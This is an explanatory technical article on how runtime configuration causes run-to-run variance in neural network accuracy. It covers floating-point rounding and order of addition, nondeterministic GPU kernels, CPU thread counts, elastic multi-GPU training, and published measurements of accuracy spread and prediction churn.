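# Run-to-run accuracy variance in neural networks caused by runtime configuration

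## What runtime configuration is and how it can change a score

The runtime configuration of a neural network is everything about how a computer runs it apart from the model, the data, the training recipe and the prompt. It includes the hardware, the number of devices that share the work, the batch size (how many examples the machine processes together), the number format, the library versions, the scheduling and the resource limits. These can affect accuracy as well as speed. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained one image classifier 16 times with the same data, code, library versions, random seeds and model of graphics card, and the finished networks classified between 77.3% and 80.2% of the test images correctly. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 83.8% did not know, or were not sure, that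 such differences exist.

That gap of 2.9 percentage points is the widest the study found among runs with fixed seeds, and the gap between the best and worst runs tends to widen with more runs. The standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, was about 0.7 points. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured smaller standard deviations in other networks, from 0.05 to 0.31 points, from the same kind of cause. The opening case is therefore a poor guide to how much scores usually vary.

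A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations that uses adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. Inference means running the trained network on new input without changing the weights. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. A random seed is the number that starts a generator of random-looking numbers, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the chip that does most of the arithmetic, and it is fast because it runs thousands of threads, or separate streams of instructions, at the same time. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices.

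### Deliberate randomness and the rest

Some of the variation between training runs is deliberate. Engineers start a network from random weights, shuffle its training data, randomly distort the training images and switch off random parts of the network at each step (a technique called dropout), because all of this tends to produce a better model. A random number generator makes these choices, so fixing its seed removes the resulting variation, which is called algorithmic variance. Implementation-level variance is whatever remains between runs after all the seeds are fixed. Pham and colleagues describe its causes as a by-product of optimizations that make the software efficient, and engineers don't introduce them to improve the model.

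Zhuang and colleagues used this distinction to design an experiment with four groups of networks. They trained the first group with nothing controlled, as most people do. For the second, they fixed the seed but left the software and hardware as they were, which isolated implementation-level variance. For the third, they isolated algorithmic variance by letting the seed vary and forcing the software into modes that always repeat exactly. The fourth was a control group with both restrictions. The design matters because fixing the seed does not make a run repeatable on its own, though readers can easily take "we fixed the seed" in a paper to mean that it does.

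The line between algorithmic and implementation-level variance is unclear in at least one case. Deep learning libraries often prepare training data with several parallel processes, which finish in an unpredictable order. The network can then receive its data in a different order on each run, even though the seed sets a single order. The resulting variance is implementation-level because it comes from timing, which no seed controls, even though data order sounds like an algorithmic matter.

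Researchers still use the division and still study one side much more than the other. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, trained networks 18,600 times and varied only the seed. Part of their reasoning was that all sources of variation have similar effects on how much trained models differ. They also point out that a seed is easy to control, while trying other hardware, operating systems or software packages takes more effort and access to different machines. That is a fair reason, but the spread from such an experiment measures only the effect of changing the seed, not how far a score would move on another GPU or with another library version.

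### Rounding and the order of addition

Timing can disturb the order of the data, but the more general source of implementation-level variance is rounding. Computers hold most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, which consists of a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fraction with a fixed number of binary digits:

value = (−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^exponent

The number of fraction bits determines the spacing between the numbers a format can hold. With *p* stored fraction bits, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 2^−*p* apart, and the spacing doubles at every power of two above that. Most results of an addition fall between two numbers that the format can hold. The hardware then rounds, by default to the nearer one, as NVIDIA's programming guide explains in *Floating-Point Computation*.

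FP32 has 23 stored fraction bits, FP16 has 10 and BF16 has 7. FP16 and BF16 both take up 16 bits, half the memory of FP32. BF16 has fewer fraction bits than FP16 because it uses more bits for the exponent. It therefore covers about the same range of magnitudes as FP32, whereas FP16 cannot represent anything above 65,504. BF16 is a common choice for running language models, so much current work uses the coarsest rounding of the three formats.

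Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 1.0, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in BF16. The next value after 1.0 that BF16 can hold is 1.0078, and the halfway point between them is about 1.0039. Adding the small numbers to 1.0 one at a time gives 1.0, because each result falls below the halfway point and is rounded down. Adding the small numbers together first gives about 0.0043, and adding that to 1.0 passes the halfway point, so the result is rounded up to 1.0078.

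- Start with 1.0 and add 0.0016. The exact result, 1.0016, lies below the halfway point, so it rounds back to 1.0. Add 0.0027 and the exact result is 1.0027, which also rounds back to 1.0. Both small numbers have vanished.
- Add the small numbers to each other first. Near zero the format is much finer, and it holds their sum, about 0.0043, with little error. Now add 1.0. The exact result, 1.0043, lies above the halfway point and rounds up to 1.0078.

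In symbols, (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), which means the addition is not associative. Swapping the two numbers in a single addition, a + b for b + a, doesn't change the result. The same three numbers give the following results in each format.

| Format | Stored fraction bits | Spacing just above 1 | (1.0 + 0.0016) + 0.0027 | 1.0 + (0.0016 + 0.0027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 1.0043 | 1.0043 |
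| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 1.0049 | 1.0039 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 1.0 | 1.0078 |

The true total is 1.0043, but in BF16 one order gives an answer that is 0.0043 too low and the other gives one that is 0.0035 too high. Two machines can therefore disagree in this way without either being faulty, and both results may be wrong. FP32 happens to give the same answer in both orders here, but more bits only make such disagreements smaller and rarer. Yuan and colleagues also add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, and with those numbers the order changes the last bits even in FP32.

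A neural network does a huge number of such sums. An operation that combines many numbers into one is called a reduction, and the more numbers it combines, the more ways there are to group them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) takes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, shuffles them 10,000 times, and adds them up after each shuffle. This produces 102 different sums, all of them tiny.

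A tiny numerical change can move a score because a score counts decisions. An image classifier selects the class with the largest output, and a language model under greedy decoding selects the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). A small change can alter either choice only when the top candidates are nearly tied. Changes can also compound, because each training step starts from the weights left by the previous step, and each token a language model generates depends on the tokens it has already generated.

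### Three routes from configuration to score

There are two quite different explanations for why and when the order of addition changes. Configuration can also change a score in a third way that doesn't involve rounding.

A computation is **nondeterministic** if repeating it under the same configuration can give a different result. The standard example on a GPU is the atomic add, an instruction that lets many threads add to one place in memory. The hardware guarantees that every addition happens, but not in what order. CPUs have the same problem. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) ran one parallel sum ten times on a CPU and got five different values, which agreed to 15 significant digits. When they forced the additions into a fixed order, all ten results were identical.

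This variation occurs even when the configurations match, so matching them more carefully doesn't help. Researchers can either use kernels that add numbers in a fixed order, or accept the variation, repeat the whole run several times and report the spread of the results.

A computation can give identical results every time under one configuration and a different result under another. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two BF16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU, and every result matched to the last bit. The kernel used the same order of addition each time, but a kernel may divide up its work differently depending on the size of the job and the chip it runs on. It might add 100 numbers as five groups of 20 in one case and straight through in another. Each method gives the same result every time it runs, but the two results can differ because the sums are rounded at different points.

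A computation is deterministic only under specified conditions. NVIDIA defines a deterministic result as the same bits from the same inputs under the same conditions, which include the device, the compiler version and settings, and the number and arrangement of threads. *Numerical accuracy* (2026), part of the documentation for the widely used deep learning library PyTorch, does not guarantee bit-for-bit agreement between releases of the library, between platforms, between CPU and GPU, or between a matrix product computed alone and the same product computed as part of a batch. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) also identifies the inference engine, the program that runs a trained model, as a previously undocumented source of variation in evaluations.

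Repeating a run under the same configuration doesn't reveal this variance, because every repeat has the same rounding. The spread is zero, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the score is solid. Experimenters can instead match and report the configurations of the runs they compare, or use kernels that keep the same order of addition when the configuration changes. Such kernels only cover the changes their designers had in mind. Batch-invariant kernels, for example, give a request the same result regardless of which other requests are processed with it, but *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that they can still give different results on different GPU designs. The system in that paper gets bitwise-identical results across GPU types by also requiring all arithmetic to go through a single standard operation that multiplies,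 adds and rounds once.

A busy server may repeat exactly for any given batch, but the batch changes with the traffic, so the same question sent twice may get two different answers. This is configuration dependence, though users can easily mistake it for nondeterminism. Setting a seed does not prevent it. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a seed controls the random choice of tokens, while numerical repeatability requires deterministic kernels and batch-invariant serving.

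In an agentic benchmark, runtime configuration can change the task itself because the computer environment is part of the problem. A model works in that environment over many steps, writing and running programs, and a grader checks the final state. If the machine kills any program that exceeds a memory limit, an agent can fail with an approach that would have worked on a larger machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) says that two agents with different resource budgets and time limits "aren't taking the same test".

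Neither exact arithmetic nor FP32, which reduces rounding differences, would help that agent. Averaging over more attempts gives a more precise estimate of the score under that particular limit, but that may not be the score anyone wanted. The benchmark's definition has to include the limits. Anthropic recommends that a benchmark specify, for each task, both the memory and processing power it guarantees and the level at which the machine kills the program. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of this kind, follows a similar principle in version 4.0. If its maintainers change the resources that agents get, they issue a new major version, and everyone has to run the trials again.

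Nondeterminism, configuration dependence and a changed task can all affect a single agentic score, because the model's arithmetic runs on one machine and the agent's programs often run on another. Repeating the test under one configuration reveals only nondeterminism. Detecting the other two requires changing the configuration and comparing the scores, then reading the logs to see whether the machine stopped a program or the model wrote something different.

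## How small execution differences arise in training and grow into different models

At each training step, the program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. The gradient sets the direction in which each weight moves, and a setting called the learning rate scales the distance. One pass through all the training data is an epoch. Each number in a gradient is a sum of many terms, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits of a weight.

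### Where the differences come from

Eight features of an ordinary training setup can make two runs differ even though the seeds match.

| Source | What changes | When it changes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions | Order in which GPU threads add to one total | Any run | Nondeterministic |
| Automatic routine selection | Which kernel carries out an operation | When a different kernel wins a speed trial | Nondeterministic |
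| Parallel data loading | Order of the training examples | When worker processes finish in a different order | Nondeterministic |
| Asynchronous updates | Which version of the weights a gradient comes from | Any run | Nondeterministic |
| CPU thread count | How the program splits up a sum | When the count changes | Usually configuration-dependent |
| Gradient sums across GPUs | Order in which the GPUs' gradients add up | After a restart, or with another number of GPUs | Configuration-dependent |
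| GPU model | Kernels, and how they divide the work | On other hardware | Configuration-dependent |
| Library version | Available kernels and the rule for choosing one | After an upgrade | Configuration-dependent |

Only some operations use atomic additions, which the hardware carries out in no fixed order. In 10,000 runs on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested the PyTorch operations that the library's documentation lists as nondeterministic and saw only nine vary. Results varied more for large inputs than for small ones, because large inputs involve more additions whose order can change. A network's exposure to this variation therefore depends on its design. Graph networks, which classify an item partly from the items linked to it, rely heavily on two of the nine operations.

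Automatic kernel selection also depends on timing. NVIDIA's cuDNN library contains several kernels for the same operation, and the deep learning libraries that Pham and colleagues studied try a few of them on the first call and keep the fastest. If two kernels are almost equally fast, a brief delay elsewhere on the machine can change which one is selected. Results can therefore differ between runs even if each kernel gives the same bits every time.

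Parallel data loading can change gradients by more than rounding error. If a slow worker process pushes an example from one batch into the next, the network sees different data at both steps, so both gradients change. Asynchronous updates also disturb training more than rounding does. GPUs that train together normally wait for each other and make one joint update. In asynchronous training, each worker changes the shared weights as soon as its own gradient is ready, so timing determines which weights the next worker reads. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list asynchronous training among the sources of variation but did not test it.

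Nondeterminism and configuration dependence can occur together in CPU training. In *Nondeterministic Impact of CPU Multithreading on Training Deep Learning Systems*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues trained five open-source projects on virtual machines with 1, 2, 6 or 12 CPU threads. They fixed the seeds and repeated each setup at least 30 times.

- A chatbot and a program that recognises spoken keywords gave identical results on every run with the same number of threads, and different results with a different number.
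- A program that finds names in Chinese text also repeated exactly. Its score stayed the same to six decimal places at every thread count, although its training loss (the error measure that training tries to reduce) differed very slightly.
- A heart-diagnosis network scored 84.08% on every run with one thread and 85.16% on every run with two. With 6 or 12 threads, its score varied from run to run.
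- A clickbait detector varied even with one thread, though one particular score came up in 334 of its 1,000 runs. Competition between threads can't easily explain that, so some other source was probably still active.

Of these, the heart-diagnosis network is the most misleading for anyone who tests repeatability on a small machine. Its thirty runs on two threads matched, which would have looked like proof that the program was deterministic.

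Xiao and colleagues also compared the chatbot's training loss with one thread and with two. The losses matched to the last printed digit for eight training steps, then differed at the ninth, where they were 8.22954941 and 8.22954845. By epoch 132, the chatbot's accuracy was 66.5% with two threads and about 74.9% with the other thread counts. The keyword recogniser had the largest accuracy gap in the study, 8.56 points, at epoch 23.

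Those figures come from the epochs at which results differed most between thread counts. Engineers usually keep the network from the epoch that scored best on a separate validation set, and with that rule the largest gaps fell to 0.09 points for the chatbot and 2.52 for the keyword recogniser. The keyword test had only 596 examples, so 2.52 points is 15 answers.

Different GPU models give different results for a similar reason. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and the runs still diverged. GPUs differ in the number and size of their computing units, so the software splits a large matrix multiplication differently on each. They also differ in the size and speed of their fast memory, which affects when each group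 of threads gets its data. The available settings can make one type of GPU repeat its own results, so the difference between types is configuration dependence, although Srivastava and colleagues call it nondeterminism. They add that the resulting models can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions.

A library upgrade can have the same effect, since a new release may bring new kernels or a new rule for choosing among them. Users can't always override that rule. *EasyScale* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports that NVIDIA's matrix library at the time offered no public way to select a particular routine on its Ampere GPUs.

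### When a job gains or loses GPUs

When several GPUs train one network, each usually holds a full copy and processes its own share of the batch. The GPUs then add their gradients together so that every copy makes the same update. To save time, the software packs the gradients into groups called buckets and passes them around a ring of GPUs. Each GPU adds its contribution in turn. A gradient's position in the bucket affects which GPU's value comes first in its sum.

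That position can change after the first batch. Li and colleagues found that PyTorch first packs gradients into buckets in an order based on the network's structure, then repacks them in the order in which they arrived. A job that stops and restarts rebuilds its communication channels, so its first batch after the restart may add the gradients in a different order from a job that never stopped.

Interruptions are common on clusters that many jobs share. In a two-day record from one company's cluster, jobs that asked for more than eight GPUs made up 61.7% of the failures that occurred when the scheduler took GPUs back, and single-GPU jobs made up 5.3%. Ordinary multi-GPU training stops if it loses one GPU. Elastic training continues with however many are available, so the hardware can change several times during training.

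Li and colleagues first measured how two existing elastic systems, TorchElastic and Pollux, affected accuracy. They trained the same image classifier with different numbers of GPUs and kept the default seed. After 100 epochs, overall accuracy differed by 0.6 points under TorchElastic and 2.8 under Pollux, and accuracy on individual classes differed by up to 7.4 and 17.3 points, respectively. TorchElastic adjusted the learning rate to suit the number of GPUs, and Pollux adjusted both the learning rate and the batch size, so the runs followed different training recipes and the gaps should not be attributed to rounding.

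EasyScale, built by Li and colleagues, keeps the training recipe fixed when the available GPUs change. A user who asks for four workers always gets four logical workers, each with its own share of the batch, place in the ring and random-number state. If only two GPUs are free, each runs two workers in turn, and the update waits until all four have finished. After a restart, EasyScale restores the previous packing of the buckets from a saved record. It can also force different types of GPU to use the same kernels.

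The researchers could switch these protections on separately, so their test also shows when each source takes effect. They trained eight models for 100 batches on four V100 GPUs, then 100 on two V100s, then 100 on one V100 and two older P100s. They compared the training loss with the loss from ordinary training that used four V100s throughout.

| Protections switched on | Where the loss first differed |
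|---|---|
| Fixed seeds and deterministic kernels | After the first restart |
| The same, plus the saved gradient order | When the P100s joined |
| The same, plus identical kernels on both GPU types | Nowhere |

They published the curves for two of the eight models and reported similar results for the other six. They ran only 300 batches and compared loss, not final accuracy. Still, if the bits match at every step, there is no difference to grow, so a longer run should match too, unless it involves a source of variation that the test did not cover.

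### Every source gives about the same spread

Summers and Dinneen tested whether large disturbances, such as a new set of initial weights, matter more than tiny rounding differences. They trained ResNet-14, a 14-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. To study one source of variation, they trained 100 networks that differed only in the seed for that source. Low-level cuDNN operations have no seed, so the researchers could only switch their nondeterministic versions on or off. In one check, the nondeterministic versions changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%.

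Each network trained for 500 epochs, and the baseline accuracy was 90.0%. The last column below gives churn, which is the share of test examples on which two trained networks make different predictions, averaged over pairs.

| What varied between the 100 runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random distortion of images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
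| cuDNN only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| Data order, distortion and cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| All sources | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The standard deviations have an uncertainty of 0.01 to 0.02 points, so most of the differences between rows may be due to chance. The cuDNN figure falls within the range that Zhuang and colleagues found for implementation-level variance in other networks. The other sources exceed it by surprisingly little. Rounding differences in cuDNN alone produced almost as much variation as redrawing every initial weight.

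These sources do not add up in the usual way. If they acted independently and each contributed its own share, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) would add, and the total for all four would be

√(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.47 points.

Summers and Dinneen measured a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.26 percentage points when all four sources of randomness varied. If the variances of the sources added, the total would be 0.47 points, and making cuDNN deterministic would reduce it to 0.41. But varying only the data order, with cuDNN already deterministic, gave 0.25 points, about the same as the measured total. Fixing every seed and leaving cuDNN nondeterministic gave 0.22. Holding the initial weights constant while the other three sources varied also gave 0.22, and churn, the share of predictions that differ between runs, did not change.

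Any one of these sources seems to be enough to send training to a more or less random member of a large family of similar networks. Adding another source only picks again from the same family, so it barely widens the spread in accuracy. Eliminating the spread requires removing every source, because even one that remains will produce nearly all of it.

### From one bit to a different network

The bottom row of the table comes from Summers and Dinneen's search for the smallest change that would still produce the full spread. They picked one weight in the first layer at random and moved it to the next value a 32-bit number can hold. A change of this size would take a weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two runs were otherwise identical.

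After one epoch (about 98 batches in this setup), the original network's accuracy was 25.74% and the altered network's was 25.56%, a gap of 0.18 percentage points. The gap grew to 2.33 points after two epochs (33.45% against 31.12%) and 10.42 points after three (41.27% against 30.85%).

The 10-point gap had nearly closed by the end of training, when the original network scored 90.0% and the altered one 90.12%. Accuracy climbs steeply in the first few epochs, so two networks that improve at slightly different moments can briefly have very different scores. The early gap is good evidence that the runs had separated, but a poor predictor of the difference in their final scores. The finished networks differ mainly in which images they get wrong. When the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times with a different random bit each time, pairs of finished networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test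 images.

Summers and Dinneen express this sensitivity as a condition number, which divides the change in a result by the change in the input that caused it:

condition number = ‖change in final result‖ / ‖change in initial weights‖

For the accuracy of this pair, the ratio is 0.12 points divided by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which they report as 2.6 × 10⁸. For cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability, they report 1.8 × 10⁷. The accuracy figure depends on counting in percentage points, and would be a hundred times smaller if accuracy were measured as a fraction. The ratio also can't predict the effect of another disturbance, because the size of the result hardly depends on the size of the cause. Replacing all the initial weights is an enormously larger change than flipping one bit, yet it leads to about the same spread, so its ratio is far smaller.

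Some simple mathematics explains why a gap can grow at all. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, derive the standard approximation for two copies of a network that train on the same batches. For a single direction in the space of weights, it is

gap after the step ≈ (1 − ηh) × gap before the step,

where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move in that direction. If h lies between 0 and 2/η, the factor is between −1 and 1 and the gap shrinks. If h is negative, as it is near the top of a hill in the loss, the factor is greater than 1 and the gap grows. It also grows if h is greater than 2/η, because each step then overshoots the bottom of the valley by more than the last. Even a factor of 1.01 would multiply a gap by about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

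This approximation predicts exponential growth as long as the factor stays above 1. Kwok and colleagues tested this in a 20-layer classifier and didn't find exponential growth over training as a whole. The distance between the copies followed almost the same growth curve for every size of initial disturbance they tried. So the approximation explains how separation can begin but not how far it goes.

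Linear models, by contrast, have no hidden layers, and their cross-entropy loss is convex, meaning its curvature is never negative. When Summers and Dinneen made the same one-bit change to linear models, no test predictions changed. The altered model stayed close to the original throughout training, and the final cross-entropy varied by only about 10⁻⁷. Adding one fully connected hidden layer raised the standard deviation of accuracy to 0.28 points.

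In linear models, the size of the cause affects how much the results vary. Changing only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.03 points and churn of 0.5%, while all sources together gave 0.10 points and 5.5%. The nearly equal effects of all sources are therefore specific to networks with hidden layers, whose training amplifies small differences.

Small differences probably also need time to grow. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained 1,000 copies of a small graph network for ten epochs, with one nondeterministic operation as the only source of variation. All 1,000 ended up with different weights, but their losses were similar, and the average relative difference measured with deterministic inference was only about four parts in a million. Differences in weights are easy to detect, but they don't always lead to differences in behavior that a user would notice.

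### Early and late disturbances

Summers and Dinneen found that making only the first few epochs of training repeatable does little to reduce the spread in final accuracy. They trained networks identically for a set number of epochs, then let one source of variation act until the end, using 100 networks for each starting point. When the variation began after epoch 50 of 500, the spread was nearly as large as when it began at the start. Later starting points reduced it only gradually.

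Kwok and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies, disturbed one of them once, and then trained both on identical batches with deterministic settings. Without a disturbance, the copies stayed identical to the last bit. With one, they measured the loss barrier between the two finished networks. This involves mixing the two sets of weights, *w* and *w*′, in every proportion α from 0 to 1 and finding how far the loss rises above the level expected from the two ends:

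barrier = max over α of [ L(α*w* + (1 − α)*w*′) − αL(*w*) − (1 − α)L(*w*′) ]

A barrier near zero suggests that both networks lie in the same valley of the loss, while a high barrier means that training took them to different valleys. Changing a single weight before training reliably produced a barrier, even though the change was much smaller than hardware noise. The same small disturbances had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, a disturbance had to be about 10% as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier.

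Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the variation continue at every step after it began. Repeated disturbances may have a lasting effect where a single small one late in training might fade. The measurements also differ. Kwok and colleagues point out that two networks in the same valley can still classify individual images differently, so a barrier of zero is compatible with some spread in accuracy. Summers and Dinneen's late-onset experiment is the closer match to a whole run on a machine that rounds differently at every step.

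Neither group found a training recipe that removes the instability. Summers and Dinneen trained for 50 to 2,000 epochs, varied the learning rate, tried other optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes), and capped the size of the gradients, but none of these reduced the spread. Kwok and colleagues lowered the barriers by raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and by using a wider, shallower network. Combining the two helped further, but an early disturbance still produced a barrier. Their paper contradicts itself on batch size and weight decay (a rule that keeps weights small). The main text says that larger batches increase stability and weight decay reduces it, while the appendix says the opposite about both.

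### Larger networks and fine-tuning

Much of the detailed evidence on individual sources comes from networks like ResNet-14, which is tiny by current standards. Summers and Dinneen also tested their result in other settings. Their largest test used ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, with 20 runs for each condition. The standard deviation was 0.10 points for all sources together and 0.09 for a one-bit change. In a small language model, the two were again almost equal. The one-bit change had a weaker effect on MNIST, an easy test of handwritten digits on which the network scored about 99%, with churn of 0.30% against 0.56% for all sources.

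Wider networks varied much less between runs. When the researchers trained versions of ResNet-14 from one-eighth to eight times the normal width, the standard deviation from all sources fell from 0.86 points in the narrowest to 0.13 in the widest, and churn fell from 40.8% to 3.8%. A one-bit change produced most or all of the variation at every width. The wider networks were also more accurate, so it's hard to tell whether width itself reduced the variation or whether these networks were unsure about fewer examples. The 0.22-point figure is for one network on one dataset and does not carry over to others.

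Most people who train large models today use fine-tuning, which means they start from an existing model and continue training it on a new task. Kwok and colleagues found fine-tuning generally more stable than training from random weights. They took a 50-layer image classifier trained on one set of images and fine-tuned it on another. Disturbances of up to 1% of the size of the initial weights left barriers of 0.00 or 0.01.

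Small differences in the weights still grew, even though fine-tuning kept both networks in the same valley of the loss landscape. In one set of these runs, a disturbance of 0.001% left the two finished networks at a distance of 39.4, and a disturbance a thousand times larger left them at 40.4.

More pre-training did not always make models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two tasks that involve judging how one sentence relates to another, the model with the most pre-training had the highest barriers. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on mathematics problems. In both the language models and image models with up to 632 million weights, earlier and larger disturbances led to higher barriers.

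This extends the evidence for instability from small classifiers to models with a billion weights, but it doesn't show that the accuracy figures also carry over. A barrier describes the path between two networks, not the gap between their test scores, and the fine-tuning results average only two runs each. Even the smallest disturbance is enough to change the outcome in a network that starts from random weights, but in fine-tuning a rounding difference may be too small to send the model to another valley. However, rounding differences recur at every step. Kwok and colleagues compared a single disturbance with continuous variation in data order and augmentation, and the continuous variation produced barriers at least as high.

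## How much trained accuracy varies between identical runs

Two studies supply most of the published figures on how much accuracy varies between runs with fixed seeds. Their measurements agree better than their conclusions, which seem to conflict. Pham and colleagues reported differences of up to 2.9 percentage points between runs, while Zhuang and colleagues wrote that overall accuracy is "not noticeably impacted". Both groups trained image classifiers on graphics cards from 2016 to 2018, so their results describe an earlier period, but Coakley and Gundersen still cited the 2.9-point figure in 2026.

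### Sixteen runs at a time

Pham and colleagues trained 2,304 networks in 144 sets of 16, using the same configuration within each set. Training took 4,838 hours of GPU time. The six architectures ranged from LeNet1, which has 7,206 weights and classifies handwritten digits, to WRN-28-10, which has 36.5 million and classifies photographs into 100 classes. They fixed the random seeds in some sets but not in others. The table gives the widest accuracy gap they found for each architecture under any combination of library versions, in percentage points.

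| Network | Test images | Range, seeds free | Standard deviation, seeds free | Range, seeds fixed | Standard deviation, seeds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | MNIST digits | 10.8 | 2.6 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| LeNet4 | MNIST digits | 10.6 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| LeNet5 | MNIST digits | 90.4 | 38.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| ResNet38 | CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
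| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

Fixing the seeds made a large difference only for the three small digit-recognition networks. Some random initial weights train very badly in these networks, and four of the 16 LeNet5 runs without fixed seeds finished below 20% accuracy. A fixed seed gives every run the same initial weights, so if those weights are good, all the runs avoid this failure. In the three larger networks, fixing the seeds did not detectably narrow the spread. Summers and Dinneen's later experiments are consistent with this, since any one source of variation produced nearly the full spread.

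Pham and colleagues observed that accuracy generally varied more in more complex networks, though ResNet38 was an exception. Their larger networks also classified harder images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of network size from that of task difficulty. LeNet1 gets almost every digit right, so there are few images on which two runs could differ. Its range of 0.1 points amounts to only two or three images. The choice of library mattered little. ResNet56 had a range of 1.9 points in TensorFlow and 1.5 in CNTK, another deep learning library.

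Among the 16 fixed-seed runs of WRN-28-10 with the 2.9-point gap, accuracy on photographs of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. The test set had 21 camels, so the worst run recognised 8 of them and the best recognised 19. Pham and colleagues argue that a shortage of images does not explain the gap, because the other classes had similar numbers. But this doesn't rule out a shortage, since all 100 classes were small and camels were the most extreme case among them.

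### Small spreads and many changed predictions

Zhuang and colleagues compared three NVIDIA cards, the P100, V100 and RTX5000. They trained ten networks (five for ImageNet) for each combination of card, task and type of randomness. These are the standard deviations of accuracy with the seed fixed, in percentage points.

| Network and images | Average accuracy | P100 | RTX5000 | V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
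| Three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | about 62% | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | about 93% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | about 73% | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | about 77% | not tested | not tested | 0.05 |

A standard deviation calculated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so these figures are too imprecise to rank the cards. However, the V100 produced the most churn and the largest differences in weights. Zhuang and colleagues suggest this may be because it has more arithmetic units working in parallel (5,120, against 3,584 in the P100 and 3,072 in the RTX5000), but the evidence is weak because they compared only three cards, all from different generations.

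Average accuracy also differs between cards. With the seed fixed, the three-layer network averaged 62.36% over ten runs on the RTX5000 and 61.61% over ten runs on the P100. Chance would rarely produce a gap of 0.75 points when the runs on each card vary so little. When the seed varied between runs, the two cards' averages were only 0.04 points apart. Either the fixed-seed runs used different seeds on the two cards, or the card changed the average accuracy reached from that seed, which would be configuration dependence.

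The study also included the TPU, a Google chip that carries out its operations in a fixed order. With a fixed seed, ResNet-18's accuracy on the TPU had a standard deviation of exactly zero. When the seed varied between runs, the spread in accuracy was not clearly smaller than on the GPUs.

The TPU was still sensitive to the order of addition. The researchers put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into a single batch and changed only their order between runs. In exact arithmetic, every run would have computed the same gradient and ended with the same network, but the trained networks made different predictions.

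The design of the network had a larger effect than the choice of card. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of the current batch, cut the three-layer network's standard deviation of accuracy from 0.86 points to 0.30. The 0.86 is well above every value in this network's fixed-seed row, so it probably includes algorithmic variance.

Zhuang and colleagues found that individual predictions varied much more than accuracy. On ImageNet, two ResNet-50 networks trained with the same seed gave different answers for 14.68% of the test images on average. Two networks trained with different seeds and deterministic software disagreed on 14.89%. ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 images, so the same-seed networks disagreed on about 7,300, while a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points in accuracy is only 25 images. Accuracy hardly changes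 because each network correctly classifies almost as many images that the other gets wrong as it misclassifies images that the other gets right.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Pham and colleagues emphasise a range, while Zhuang and colleagues report standard deviations. Sixteen draws from a normal distribution span about 3.5 standard deviations on average, so a standard deviation of 0.7 points corresponds to a range of roughly 2.5 points. Zhuang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.28 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which would give a range of about 1.0 points in 16 runs.

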